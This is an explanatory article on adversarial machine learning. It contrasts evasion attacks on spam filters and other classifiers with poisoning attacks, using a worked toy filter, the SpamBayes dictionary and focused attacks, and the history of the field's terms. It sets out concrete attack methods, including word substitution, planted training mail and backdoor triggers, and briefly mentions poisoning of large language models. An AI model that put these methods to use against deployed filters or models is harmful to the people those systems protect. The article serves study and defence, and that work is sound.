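# Exploratory (Evasion) Attacks on Classifiers at Test Time, and How They Differ from Causative Attacks

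## What is a classifier, and when can an attacker interfere with it?

An exploratory attack targets a trained classifier through its inputs, without changing the classifier itself. The best-known kind is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input (a spam email, a malicious program, a road sign) so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. A causative attack, which most writers now call poisoning, interferes with training so that it produces a faulty classifier. The study of both is called adversarial machine learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could trick a simple filter and still leave the message readable. The field drew wide attention only after 2014, when others found a similar weakness in neural networks that recognise objects in images.

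A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label, which is one of a fixed set of classes. It chooses the label using features, which are measurable facts about the input. For a photograph these may be the pixel values, while for an email they can be almost anything. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives examples from SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, whose features include a subject line all in capitals, the phrase "online pharmaceutical" and a low ratio of text to image area.

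Programmers can write the rules for combining features by hand, but such rules tend to stop working as the data change. The usual method is supervised learning. People label a collection of examples, the training set, and an algorithm fits the classifier's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to them. Many classifiers then label a new input x by computing a score, g(x), and comparing it with a threshold. They assign one label to inputs that score above the threshold and the other to inputs that score below it.

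### A small spam filter

Suppose someone trains a filter on 200 emails, 100 of them spam and 100 legitimate. Its features are words, and for each word the filter registers only whether a message contains it, ignoring how often and where. Training is then a matter of counting. "Pills" occurs in 40 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones, "cheap" in 30 and 5. Each word gets a weight:

$$w(\text{word}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

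The filter estimates each probability as the share of messages that contain the word, after adding 1 to each count and 2 to each total (2 because a word can be either present or absent). With this correction, called add-one smoothing, "pills" has a probability of 41/102 in spam instead of 40/100. Without it, a word that occurred in one spam message and no legitimate ones would have an infinite weight and would determine the classification regardless of the rest of the email.

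| Word | Spam messages | Legitimate messages | Smoothed ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 40 | 2 | 41/3 | 2.61 |
| cheap | 30 | 5 | 31/6 | 1.64 |

A word more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight, and a word that appeared in none of the 200 messages has a weight of zero. The filter scores a message by adding the weights of the words it contains, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. An email reading "cheap pills" scores 4.26 (adding the rounded weights gives 4.25), so the filter blocks it.

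The cutoff is zero because adding logarithms multiplies the ratios behind them, and a total of zero means a ratio of 1. At that point the words are equally likely in either class, and the training set held equal numbers of both, so there is no other reason to favour one. For this pair of words, 41/3 times 31/6 is about 71, so by the filter's estimate they are 71 times as likely to appear in a spam message as in a legitimate one. The multiplication is valid only if words occur independently of one another within each class. They plainly don't, which is why Jurafsky and Martin call this family of classifiers "naive" Bayes. The toy filter also ignores absent words, which count as evidence in the full version described in the textbook section *The Bernoulli model*.

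This classifier is linear because its score is a weighted sum of the features. Each possible message is a point in a space with one axis per word. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat surface, called the decision boundary, with blocked messages on one side and delivered ones on the other. A neural network's boundary can bend in complicated ways, but it also separates inputs that get different labels.

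The filter makes mistakes even without an attacker. A pharmacist's note that mentions pills and has no words with negative weights scores 2.61, so the filter blocks it. This is a false positive, a harmless input that the classifier flags as harmful. Spam that avoids every suspicious word gets through, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 would let the pharmacist's note through and still block "cheap pills", but it would also let through any spam whose only suspicious word was "pills". A single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for the 100 tweets in a million that discuss its pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them.

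### The same-distribution assumption

The weights in the table describe 200 old emails. They are useful for tomorrow's mail only if tomorrow's mail resembles the old, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption: the training data and the data that the classifier later labels come from the same probability distribution. In the notation of Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, it reads

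$$P^{\text{tr}}(X,Y) = P^{\text{te}}(X,Y)$$

where X stands for the inputs, Y for their true labels, and the superscripts for training and test. The equation covers both which inputs turn up and which labels belong to them.

A designer wants a classifier that makes few errors on future inputs, but nobody has those inputs at training time. Many learning algorithms therefore minimise the error on the training set instead, usually with a penalty for overcomplicated classifiers. The training error is close to the true error when the training examples are plentiful and come from the same distribution as the future inputs. A low training error guarantees very little if the distributions differ.

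Training and test data often differ even when no attacker is involved. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past use, temperature and humidity, and fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. They also imagine a classifier trained on dogs and cats that is given a fox to classify.

An attacker creates the mismatch on purpose and, as Barreno and colleagues point out, can do so with some control over either the training data or the test data. Spammers have manipulated test data for years. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text-only filters could not find it. An attacker who gets doctored messages into the 200 training examples changes the counts, so the filter learns the statistics of mail that nobody ordinarily sends.

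A deliberate shift is worse than ordinary drift because the attacker can search for rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may well find it.

The standard assumption also requires test inputs to be independent of one another, though this half gets less attention. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) shows how much damage an attacker can do by violating only this half. Suppose an image classifier has an error rate of 2% and an attacker may submit 10,000 images. The attacker sends ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, and then sends that image for the remaining 9,950. The error rate rises to about 99.5%, although the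 attacker has not altered any pixels. This calculation assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image and that the attacker can see which answers are wrong.

### Threat models

Whether a classifier is secure depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, which together make up the threat model. Carlini and colleagues want every proposed defence to state a threat model, partly because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

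Attackers differ in the kind of error they want to cause. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a virus author wants a detector to miss the virus (a false negative), while an unscrupulous merchant wants a competitor's web shop to turn away customers as intruders (false positives). The first is an integrity violation, in which harmful inputs get through, and the second is an availability violation, in which legitimate users can no longer use the system. Biggio and Roli add privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts protected information about the system, its users or its data. They also distinguish attacks by how specific the attacker's goal is. A spammer may need to deliver one particular message, or may be satisfied if any of a thousand variants arrives.

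An attacker's capability is what the attacker can change and by how much. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists control over part of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the test inputs, as well as the ability to send queries and read the answers. It treats separately whether the attacker can also choose the labels of the training examples. Some limit on changes is needed for an attack to be meaningful, since an attacker who could swap a picture of a dog for a picture of an aeroplane would always get the answer "aeroplane". Research on images therefore usually caps the size of the change. Carlini and colleagues note that for malware, keeping the change small may not matter, as long as the rewritten program still does its harm.

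The field describes an attacker's knowledge of a classifier as white-box (full), gray-box (partial) or black-box (little or none). Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

A white-box attacker knows all four. Against the toy filter, that means having the whole table of weights, 2.61 and 1.64 included.

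A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the classifier. In Biggio and Roli's typical case, the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but does not have the training data or the weights. A spammer in this position could collect a few hundred emails, train a similar filter and practise on it. Definitions of the term vary. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), use it only for attackers who know a model's architecture and training set-up but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use it for any level of knowledge between the white-box and black-box extremes.

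A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge of the model and can at most send queries and see the outputs. Our spammer might open an account behind the filter, send it test messages and see which ones arrive.

The term "black box" usually overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker knows what the classifier is for and must have some idea of which changes could affect it. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs won't help it evade a detector that watches what programs do when they run.

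Much also depends on what the system returns for each query. Duddu and colleagues distinguish systems that return only a label from those that return the scores of the top few classes or of all of them, and they separately count how many queries the attacker may send. In the toy filter, a spammer who learns only that a message was blocked cannot tell whether the last rewording helped, but one who sees the score fall from 4.26 to 3 can tell that it did. *SoK* (2026), a different survey, on privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, argues for stating what the attacker knows of the model separately from what the system discloses. In one case it cites, the service hides the parameters but returns gradients, from which the attacker can work out how the output would respond to a small change in each feature, so neither "black-box" nor "white-box" describes the attacker's access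 well.

In deciding how much a defender should assume the attacker knows, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Barreno and colleagues likewise prefer to overestimate the attacker. This is sensible for testing, since a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should hold against a less informed one, whereas passing a test against a weaker attacker doesn't show that it would withstand a fully informed one.

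A successful white-box attack is good evidence that a classifier has a weakness, but weak evidence that anyone will exploit it. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cautions that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble real ones. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) adds that research often treats knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent, and asks that assessments also consider costs. Carlini and colleagues concede that few people stand to make money by causing a self-driving car to misread a sign.

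### The two points of entry

Most classifiers have two phases. During training time, an algorithm fits the parameters to data. The developers then usually freeze the parameters, and at test time (also called "deployment" or "inference" time) the classifier labels new inputs. Despite the name, test time includes all ordinary use of the classifier, not just laboratory trials. Data enter in both phases, so an outsider who cannot touch the code or the parameters can still try to tamper with the data.

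One way to attack a classifier is to tamper with its training data, which is called a causative attack. A spammer who gets messages into a spam filter's next training set can change the filter's weights, and so change how it treats everyone's mail. The difficult part is making sure that the filter trains on the planted messages. Barreno and colleagues think this is realistic in many cases, since some systems train on all the mail they receive, but careful labelling by hand can at least stop the attacker from choosing the labels.

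The attacker's other option is to change the input at test time. In this exploratory attack, the spammer rewords the message while the weights stay at 2.61 and 1.64. This requires much less access, because a spam filter has to accept mail from strangers to be useful.

The training and test phases are not always separate. Barreno and colleagues allow for classifiers that retrain periodically on both old and new data, so a message classified on Monday may be a training example by Friday.

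## What separates an exploratory attack from a causative one?

A causative attack influences what the classifier learns, and an exploratory attack does not. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues made this distinction in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), as part of a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, with a network intrusion detector as their running example. Barreno and colleagues extended the taxonomy in 2010 and reworked the examples around spam.

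### Eight kinds of attack

Barreno and colleagues call the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks the attack's influence. They also classify attacks by security violation (integrity or availability) and by specificity (one input for a targeted attack, a broad class for an indiscriminate one). Specificity is really a spectrum, but treating it as a choice between two gives eight classes in all. For a spam filter they look like this:

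| Influence and violation | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to pass one particular spam | Train it to pass any of several spams |
| Causative, availability | Train the filter to block a certain message | Train it to block normal email broadly |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam | Disguise any spam that will get through |
| Exploratory, availability | Flood one chosen inbox | Flood any of several inboxes |

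In the causative integrity attack, the spammer prepares the filter to accept a spam message before sending it. Suppose the message is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless mail that uses the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter trains on the harmless mail as legitimate, it learns to let the spam through. Barreno and colleagues expect this to be harder with a word like "Viagra", which is already a strong sign of spam.

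In the causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam. The filter trains on these messages, learns to associate the ordinary words with spam and starts blocking normal mail. In the exploratory integrity attack, the spammer alters the headers or swaps common spam words for rarer synonyms.

The example of an exploratory availability attack fits less well. A spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounces, holiday replies and angry complaints. The attack doesn't require the filter to make a mistake, because the replies aren't spam. Barreno and colleagues concede that such attacks rarely involve the learning part of a system, and suspect that there are easier ways to cause a denial of service without influencing training. Biggio and Roli leave the corresponding cell of their table empty.

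Of the three axes, influence determines what the attacker can do, while security violation and specificity determine which errors benefit the attacker.

### Two games

Barreno and colleagues define the distinction precisely by describing each attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a learning algorithm, H, and the attacker picks one or two procedures for producing data. A_E shapes the test data (E is for "evaluation"), and A_T shapes the training data.

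| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defender moves | Choose H | Choose H |
| 2. Attacker moves | Choose A_E | Choose A_T and A_E |
| 3. Training data | Draw a training set X from a fixed distribution | Draw X from a distribution that A_T produces |
| 4. Training | Compute the classifier f = H(X) | Compute f = H(X) |
| 5. Test data | Draw a test set E from a distribution that A_E(X, f) produces | Draw E from a distribution that A_E(X, f) produces |
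| 6. Scoring | Add up the cost of f's labels on E | Add up the cost of f's labels on E |

A_E might be a rule such as "look up the filter's weights and add the words with the most negative weights". It can also include sending queries to the classifier, which Barreno and colleagues call probing. A_T can range from complete control over some training examples to a slight bias in how the defender's data arise. The scoring step uses a cost for each combination of input, true label and assigned label. An integrity attack puts high costs on false negatives, and a targeted attack puts them on only a few inputs.

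The exploratory game is the causative game without A_T. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with the later NIST taxonomy, states that an exploratory attacker does not use A_T and so affects only the test data. A causative attacker with both procedures can therefore do anything an exploratory attacker can, by leaving the training data alone. But some causative attackers don't have both. Someone who poisons a filter so that it blocks a rival's legitimate mail, for example, does not write that mail and so cannot control the test inputs that matter.

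The attacker also has different information at training time and at test time. A_E takes the finished classifier f as an input, so an attacker who can learn about f can tailor the test data to it. A_T runs before f exists, so the attacker must predict which classifier H will produce from the planted data. This difference is smaller in Barreno and colleagues' repeated game, where both players see everything from earlier rounds.

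### Two optimisation problems

For the two-class filter, an evader who knows the classifier has to solve

$$\min_{x'} \; g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}$$

Here x is the original message, x′ the altered one, g the score, and d a measure of how much the two messages differ. The perturbation budget, d_max, is the largest change the attacker may make. This is a simplified form of the problem in Biggio and Roli, where there can be many classes and the attacker maximises the margin by which some wrong class outscores the right one. Their attacker must also keep each feature within its permitted range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel. In both versions the classifier stays fixed throughout the search, and the attacker can work on each input separately.

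Poisoning is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another:

$$\max_{D_c} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_c,\, w)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The defender's algorithm fits the parameters w to the clean training data, D_tr, together with the planted data, D_c. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the planted data that make the resulting classifier do as badly as possible on D_val, a set of clean examples the attacker keeps to measure the damage. If the attacker wants particular mistakes, Biggio and Roli replace the labels in D_val with the ones the attacker wants and minimise the loss instead of maximising it.

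The planted data affect the attacker's objective only through w*, the parameters learned in training, so the attacker must work out what classifier a candidate set of planted data would produce in order to judge it. For simpler models, a common shortcut replaces the inner problem of training the classifier with conditions that hold at its solution. This gives a formula for the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the planted data. Biggio and Roli report that poisoning still takes much more computation than evasion, because the attacker must retrain the classifier after each adjustment. They consider the shortcut impractical for deep networks and propose "back-gradient" poisoning, which gets the gradient by running the training procedure in reverse. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes this method as approximating the answer without explicitly solving the inner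 problem.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, fits indiscriminate attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors into a single bilevel problem. A backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger. The survey's formula includes a term for changes to the test input, which is zero except for backdoors. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses the same two-level structure and lets the attacker optimise the planted points one at a time, in batches or all at once.

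Solving the poisoning problem exactly requires knowing the defender's training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* acknowledges that this is generally unrealistic. An attacker could instead collect a surrogate training set from the same distribution, while an attack with full knowledge of the data represents the worst case.

### The toy filter, attacked both ways

The toy spam filter gives "cheap pills" a score of 4.26 and blocks anything above zero. To evade it, the spammer needs to add words with negative weights. "Meeting" occurs in 2 spam messages and 40 legitimate ones, so its weight is −2.61, and "agenda", with counts of 1 and 23, has a weight of −2.48. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1.64, still above the threshold. Adding "agenda" as well lowers it to −0.84, and the message gets through. The filter hasn't changed, and it will still block "cheap pills" without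 the extra words.

To poison the filter, the spammer instead gets 60 messages reading "cheap pills" into the training set as legitimate mail. The filter now has 160 legitimate examples, of which 62 contain "pills" and 65 contain "cheap". Retraining gives these weights:

| Word | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 2.61 | 0.03 |
| cheap | 1.64 | −0.29 |
| meeting | −2.61 | −2.15 |
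| agenda | −2.48 | −2.02 |

The unaltered message now scores −0.26, so it passes, whoever sends it. The weights of "meeting" and "agenda" have moved too, although neither word occurs in the planted mail. Both words now appear in a smaller share of the legitimate examples. (This keeps the cutoff at zero. A filter that also took account of the new ratio of spam to legitimate mail would subtract a further 0.47 from every score.)

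Even this small example has the bilevel structure. A spammer who wants to plant as few messages as possible has to retrain the filter for each candidate number, because the original weights alone don't give the answer. With 47 planted messages, the retrained filter scores "cheap pills" at 0.02 and blocks it, and with 48 the score falls just below zero. Retraining this filter only requires recounting four numbers, but retraining a neural network can take days of computation.

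Whether the attack works depends on how the planted messages are labelled. If someone correctly labels the 60 messages as spam, the score of "cheap pills" rises to 5.31, and the spammer has only improved the filter. The attack therefore needs either a careless labelling process or planted messages that look harmless, such as a chatty note about finding cheap pills for an elderly dog. The filter uses only which words are present, so the note affects the score of those two words as much as a sales pitch with the same label would.

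Correct labels don't always protect the defender, however. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Newsome and others on Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer viruses by their shared features. The attacker adds irrelevant features to every malicious sample in Polygraph's training data. Polygraph correctly treats the samples as malicious, but learns to require the irrelevant features when detecting the virus. The attacker then leaves those features out, and Polygraph fails to detect the virus.

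### Poisoning a real spam filter

The toy attack took 60 of the 260 training messages, or 23%, a share few spammers could supply. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that a far smaller share could make a real filter fail. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail:

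$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where s_w is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h_w is the share of legitimate ones. With the toy filter's counts, "pills" would score 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 0.95. SpamBayes pulls this score towards a default value if it has seen the word only a few times. It then combines up to 150 of the most telling words into a message score. Messages that score up to 0.15 count as legitimate and those above 0.9 as spam, and the filter labels anything in between "unsure".

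Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send mail that the victim would train on. The attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, and the filter always trained on the attack messages as spam. This label assumption is the opposite of the one in the toy attack and much easier to meet, because the messages really are spam. Because the filter learned these messages as spam, the attacker aimed to make it block legitimate mail, either to hide a competitor's bid from the victim or to annoy the victim into turning the filter off and seeing all the spam.

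Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack is indiscriminate. Each attack message contains a huge list of words, and training on it raises the filter's spam score for all of them. The best possible attack would use every word that could appear in a message, since adding a word never lowers the expected spam score of the victim's next message. They simulated this ideal attack and compared it with two lists an attacker could actually use: the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary and the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

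The experiments used inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the Enron corpus, and tested the filter on messages held back from training. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the Aspell list because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

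Such a small share is enough because most words are rare. Huang and colleagues explain that the scores of rare words are based on little evidence and change quickly. For example, a word that appears in 50 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam has a score of 0 before smoothing. After the attack, it appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.66. The toy attacker needed so many messages because they had to overturn strong evidence about two common spam words.

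Barreno and colleagues repeated the attack in 2010 on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination. Legitimate mail fared as follows:

| Attack | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell list | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The attack is less subtle than the 1% figure makes it sound. Nelson and colleagues point out that the messages are enormous. When it made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. A defender who looked at message length would notice it at once, though Nelson and colleagues suspect that an attacker could adapt.

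The focused attack is targeted at one legitimate message that the victim will receive, perhaps a rival's bid. The attacker knows something about the message and fills the attack mail with words likely to appear in it, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages with inboxes of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages (6% of the inbox, although the paper gives 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed the label of 60% of the targets. The guessed words became much more suspicious and the rest only slightly less suspicious, so even poor guesses were useful.

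Published results differ on how many messages a focused attack needs. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, Nelson and colleagues found that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Barreno's 2008 doctoral thesis on the same work, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, reports nearly 100% for the same number of messages. The thesis results are averaged over 200 runs, and the attack messages' headers were matched more carefully to their contents. The 2010 experiments produced results closer to those in the thesis. With only 1% contamination and half the words guessed, the filter classified 94% of targets as spam or unsure. The higher figures are probably the better guide, but the size of the gap is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

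Unlike the toy poisoning, none of these attacks delivers spam directly. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack on SpamBayes that does put spam in the victim's inbox. Attackers have also tried to poison classifiers outside the laboratory. According to a 2018 survey by the security researcher Elie Bursztein, reposted by Machine Learning Times, the most common poisoning attack observed is "model skewing", in which attackers pollute the training data to shift the classifier's boundary.

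### How the two compare in practice

Evasion requires less access than poisoning, since a poisoner must also get data past whatever selection and labelling the defender uses. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tests both attacks on malware detectors, using the same kind of alteration. In the evasion attack, the attacker adds it to a malicious program. Poisoning involves adding it to harmless programs, which are correctly labelled for training, and later using it as a backdoor trigger. But the defender retrains only on the samples that differ most from earlier data, so most of these programs may never enter the training set.

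Collecting training data from the open web makes poisoning easier. *SAGE* (2026) cites a demonstration by Carlini and others that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the dataset still linked to. That is about 40,000 images, but the share is a hundredth of that used against SpamBayes, so we can't judge from the SpamBayes results how much damage it could do.

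An evader can act whenever the classifier is running and retry immediately if the attempt fails, while a poisoner has to act before training and then wait.

Waiting can save the poisoner effort, as Barreno and colleagues showed in 2006 with a simple anomaly detector. It accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and regularly retrains on what it has accepted. The attacker places points at the edge of the accepted region, which drags the average towards a target outside it, and repeats this after each retraining. If the detector starts with N ordinary points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least

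$$N\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

attack points. With 200 ordinary points, that is 344 for one radius and 1,278 for two. An attacker in a hurry needs more, because points planted early weigh down the average and make it harder to move later. The model favours the attacker, who supplies all the new data. Fresh ordinary data would pull the centre back.

*SAGE* describes the effects of poisoning as long-lasting, unlike those of evasion, which leaves the model uncorrupted. This is true but incomplete, because an evading message also keeps working as long as the defender leaves the classifier unchanged, and retraining can undo a poisoning attack. In the toy filter, if recipients report just nine of the delivered "cheap pills" messages as spam and the filter retrains on them, the score rises to 0.02 and the filter blocks the message again. How long poisoning lasts should therefore be measured, as *A Systematic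 Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) does by checking how often an attack still succeeds after further training, after a defence, or on a different task.

Poisoning changes the classifier for everyone who relies on it. Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that trains one filter on all its members' mail, so attack messages sent to one employee can cause another employee to lose a legitimate email. The poisoner's competitors may also benefit, since their "cheap pills" messages get through too. Evasion directly affects only the altered input, but the damage can spread if many people use the same classifier. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues noted that an attacker with access to a publicly distributed detector can test an intrusion on it and then expect the same intrusion to work wherever that detector is used.

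The two attacks also require effort at different times. The evader has to disguise every message, and the disguise may make it less effective as an advertisement. The poisoner does the work at the start, after which each message takes no extra effort. For a single email, adding two words is easier than planting 48 messages, but for a long campaign the poisoning might be worth the initial effort if the filter's owner doesn't notice.

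Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that a poisoner who controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can, in general, stop a learner from reliably keeping its error rate below ε. For a target error of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. This is a worst-case result that assumes the attacker has arbitrary control over those examples, and it does not account for how hard they are to plant.

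A poisoner leaves evidence in the training set, where the defender can look for it later. Biggio and Roli argue that planted examples must be outliers to have any effect. Wrong labels are especially easy to spot, so some attackers alter the features and keep the correct labels. An evader who needs only one attempt may leave only a logged message that the filter marked as harmless. Repeated probing is more visible, and in 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary.

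Poisoners can be harder to detect if they go slowly. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a system that learned the normal pattern of traffic in a large network and flagged departures from it. The attacker added junk traffic along one route, so the system learned to treat large swings there as normal and missed a later flood. When the attacker increased the junk by 5% or 15% a week, the system was missing many more attacks within a few weeks. At 1% or 2% a week, the same result took many weeks, but the attacker was less likely to be noticed.

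## Do "exploratory" and "evasion" mean the same thing?

Strictly speaking, evasion is one kind of exploratory attack. In other exploratory attacks, someone sends inputs to a trained classifier to copy it, to learn about the people in its training data or to slow it down. Many researchers still use the two words interchangeably, and the definition of "exploratory" has shifted several times since 2006.

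### The changing definitions

Barreno and colleagues wrote in their 2006 taxonomy that exploratory attacks leave training alone and use other techniques, such as probing or offline analysis, "to discover information". They counted the search for intrusions that the detector fails to recognise, so the information may just be which input gets through. Without that example, the definition would describe only reconnaissance and would exclude a spammer who simply rewords a message and sends it. The wording makes more sense because they used "attack" for an action against the learning system, such as finding a gap in the detector, and "intrusion" for an action against the computers behind it, such as breaking in through that gap.

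Barreno's 2008 thesis instead defines exploratory attacks by their timing, as attacks that "take place post-training". Its chapter on defending against them is about catching email viruses, including ones built to evade detection.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues removed the reference to information from the definition of exploratory attacks, which now "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". The standard example is a spammer who disguises a message to evade the filter. Probing became optional, and they noted that an attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may find a suitable input without sending any queries.

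A year later, Huang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2010 paper, again defined exploratory attacks in terms of information, saying that attackers use techniques such as probing to discover something about the detector "or its training data". They added the phrase about training data along with a new kind of harm, the privacy violation. They still classed the spammer's usual tricks, disguising suspicious words and adding innocent ones, as exploratory integrity attacks. Researchers in this one circle therefore changed the definition repeatedly but always counted evasion as exploratory.

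In Biggio and Roli's 2017 definition, a causative attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and an exploratory attacker only test data. They write that these scenarios are "more commonly known as poisoning and evasion attacks", treating "exploratory" and "evasion" as interchangeable. That equivalence doesn't quite fit the rest of their scheme, which includes privacy violations, because an attacker can commit those through test inputs without getting anything mislabelled.

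Some papers use both senses. *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) first contrasts exploratory attacks, which induce outputs of the attacker's choice, with "oracle" attacks, which extract the model. A few pages later, it uses "exploratory" for every attack at test time, including those that collect evidence about the model. Copying a model is therefore exploratory only in the second sense. The paper also blurs its first distinction by describing the oracle attacker as someone who "explores a model".

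*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "exploratory" in the wide sense, for all attacks in the testing phase. It divides them into evasion attacks, which cause misclassification, and oracle attacks, which gather information by querying the model. Oracle attacks include extraction (copying the model), inversion (reconstructing its training data) and membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training data). The glossary lists "poisoning attack" as a synonym for "causative attack" but lists none for "exploratory attack". In this draft, then, causative attacks are the same as poisoning attacks, but evasion attacks are only one kind of exploratory attack.

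NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023, when a replacement came out. In the 2025 edition of that replacement, Vassilev and colleagues write "deployment-time attacks" where the old draft had "exploratory attacks". Their glossary has no entry for "exploratory", "causative" or "evasion", but evasion gets its own long section, alongside poisoning and privacy attacks.

"Evasion" can also be ambiguous. It can mean a class of attack that does not interfere with training, or simply the outcome of getting past a detector, which poisoning can also achieve. Huang and colleagues used the word in the second sense when they described poisoning a network traffic detector with junk traffic. They wrote of using a causative attack "to achieve evasion" and labelled the share of floods the detector missed "evasion success".

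### Sorting five attacks

The differences are easier to see with actual cases. The table applies each short definition literally, ignoring the examples and qualifications around it.

| Attack | Discovers information (2006, 2011) | Exploits misclassifications (2010) | Manipulates only test inputs (2017, 2019) | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spam | Only if finding the disguise counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
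| Model extraction | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Membership inference | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inputs that slow the model down | No | No | Yes | No |
| White-box evasion without probes | Only if offline analysis counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the toy spam filter returns scores, a competitor can carry out model extraction with one query per word, because the score of a one-word message is that word's weight. The competitor doesn't care whether the filter labels these messages correctly, so the attack is not exploratory under the 2010 wording. But the fuller description in the same paper, of an attacker who sends new inputs and may observe the decisions, would include it.

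For membership inference, suppose an attacker has a copy of a private email and wants to know whether it was among the 100 legitimate training messages. The email contains an unusual surname that occurs in no other training message. If the email was in the training set, the surname has a smoothed ratio of 1/2 and a weight of −0.69. If it wasn't, the weight is zero. Querying the surname alone therefore reveals whether the email was used in training, again without any misclassification. With larger models, the evidence is less direct. As Tabassi and colleagues explain, the attacker looks for differences in the model's confidence between examples that were in the training data and examples that weren't. The 2011 wording suits this attack best because it explicitly mentions the training data.

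Inputs that slow a model down are the hardest to categorise. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks. The attacker needs only query access, and sends queries that make the model take longer and use far more energy. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues imagined a similar attack on spam filters. Filters that analyse attached images are much slower than those that read only text, so an attacker could send masses of images to delay the mail or perhaps block it. They listed this as an exploratory availability attack, even though the attacker exploits no misclassification and learns nothing. The 2019 draft lists slow responses among the possible consequences of an attack, but they belong to neither of its two branches, evasion and oracle attacks.

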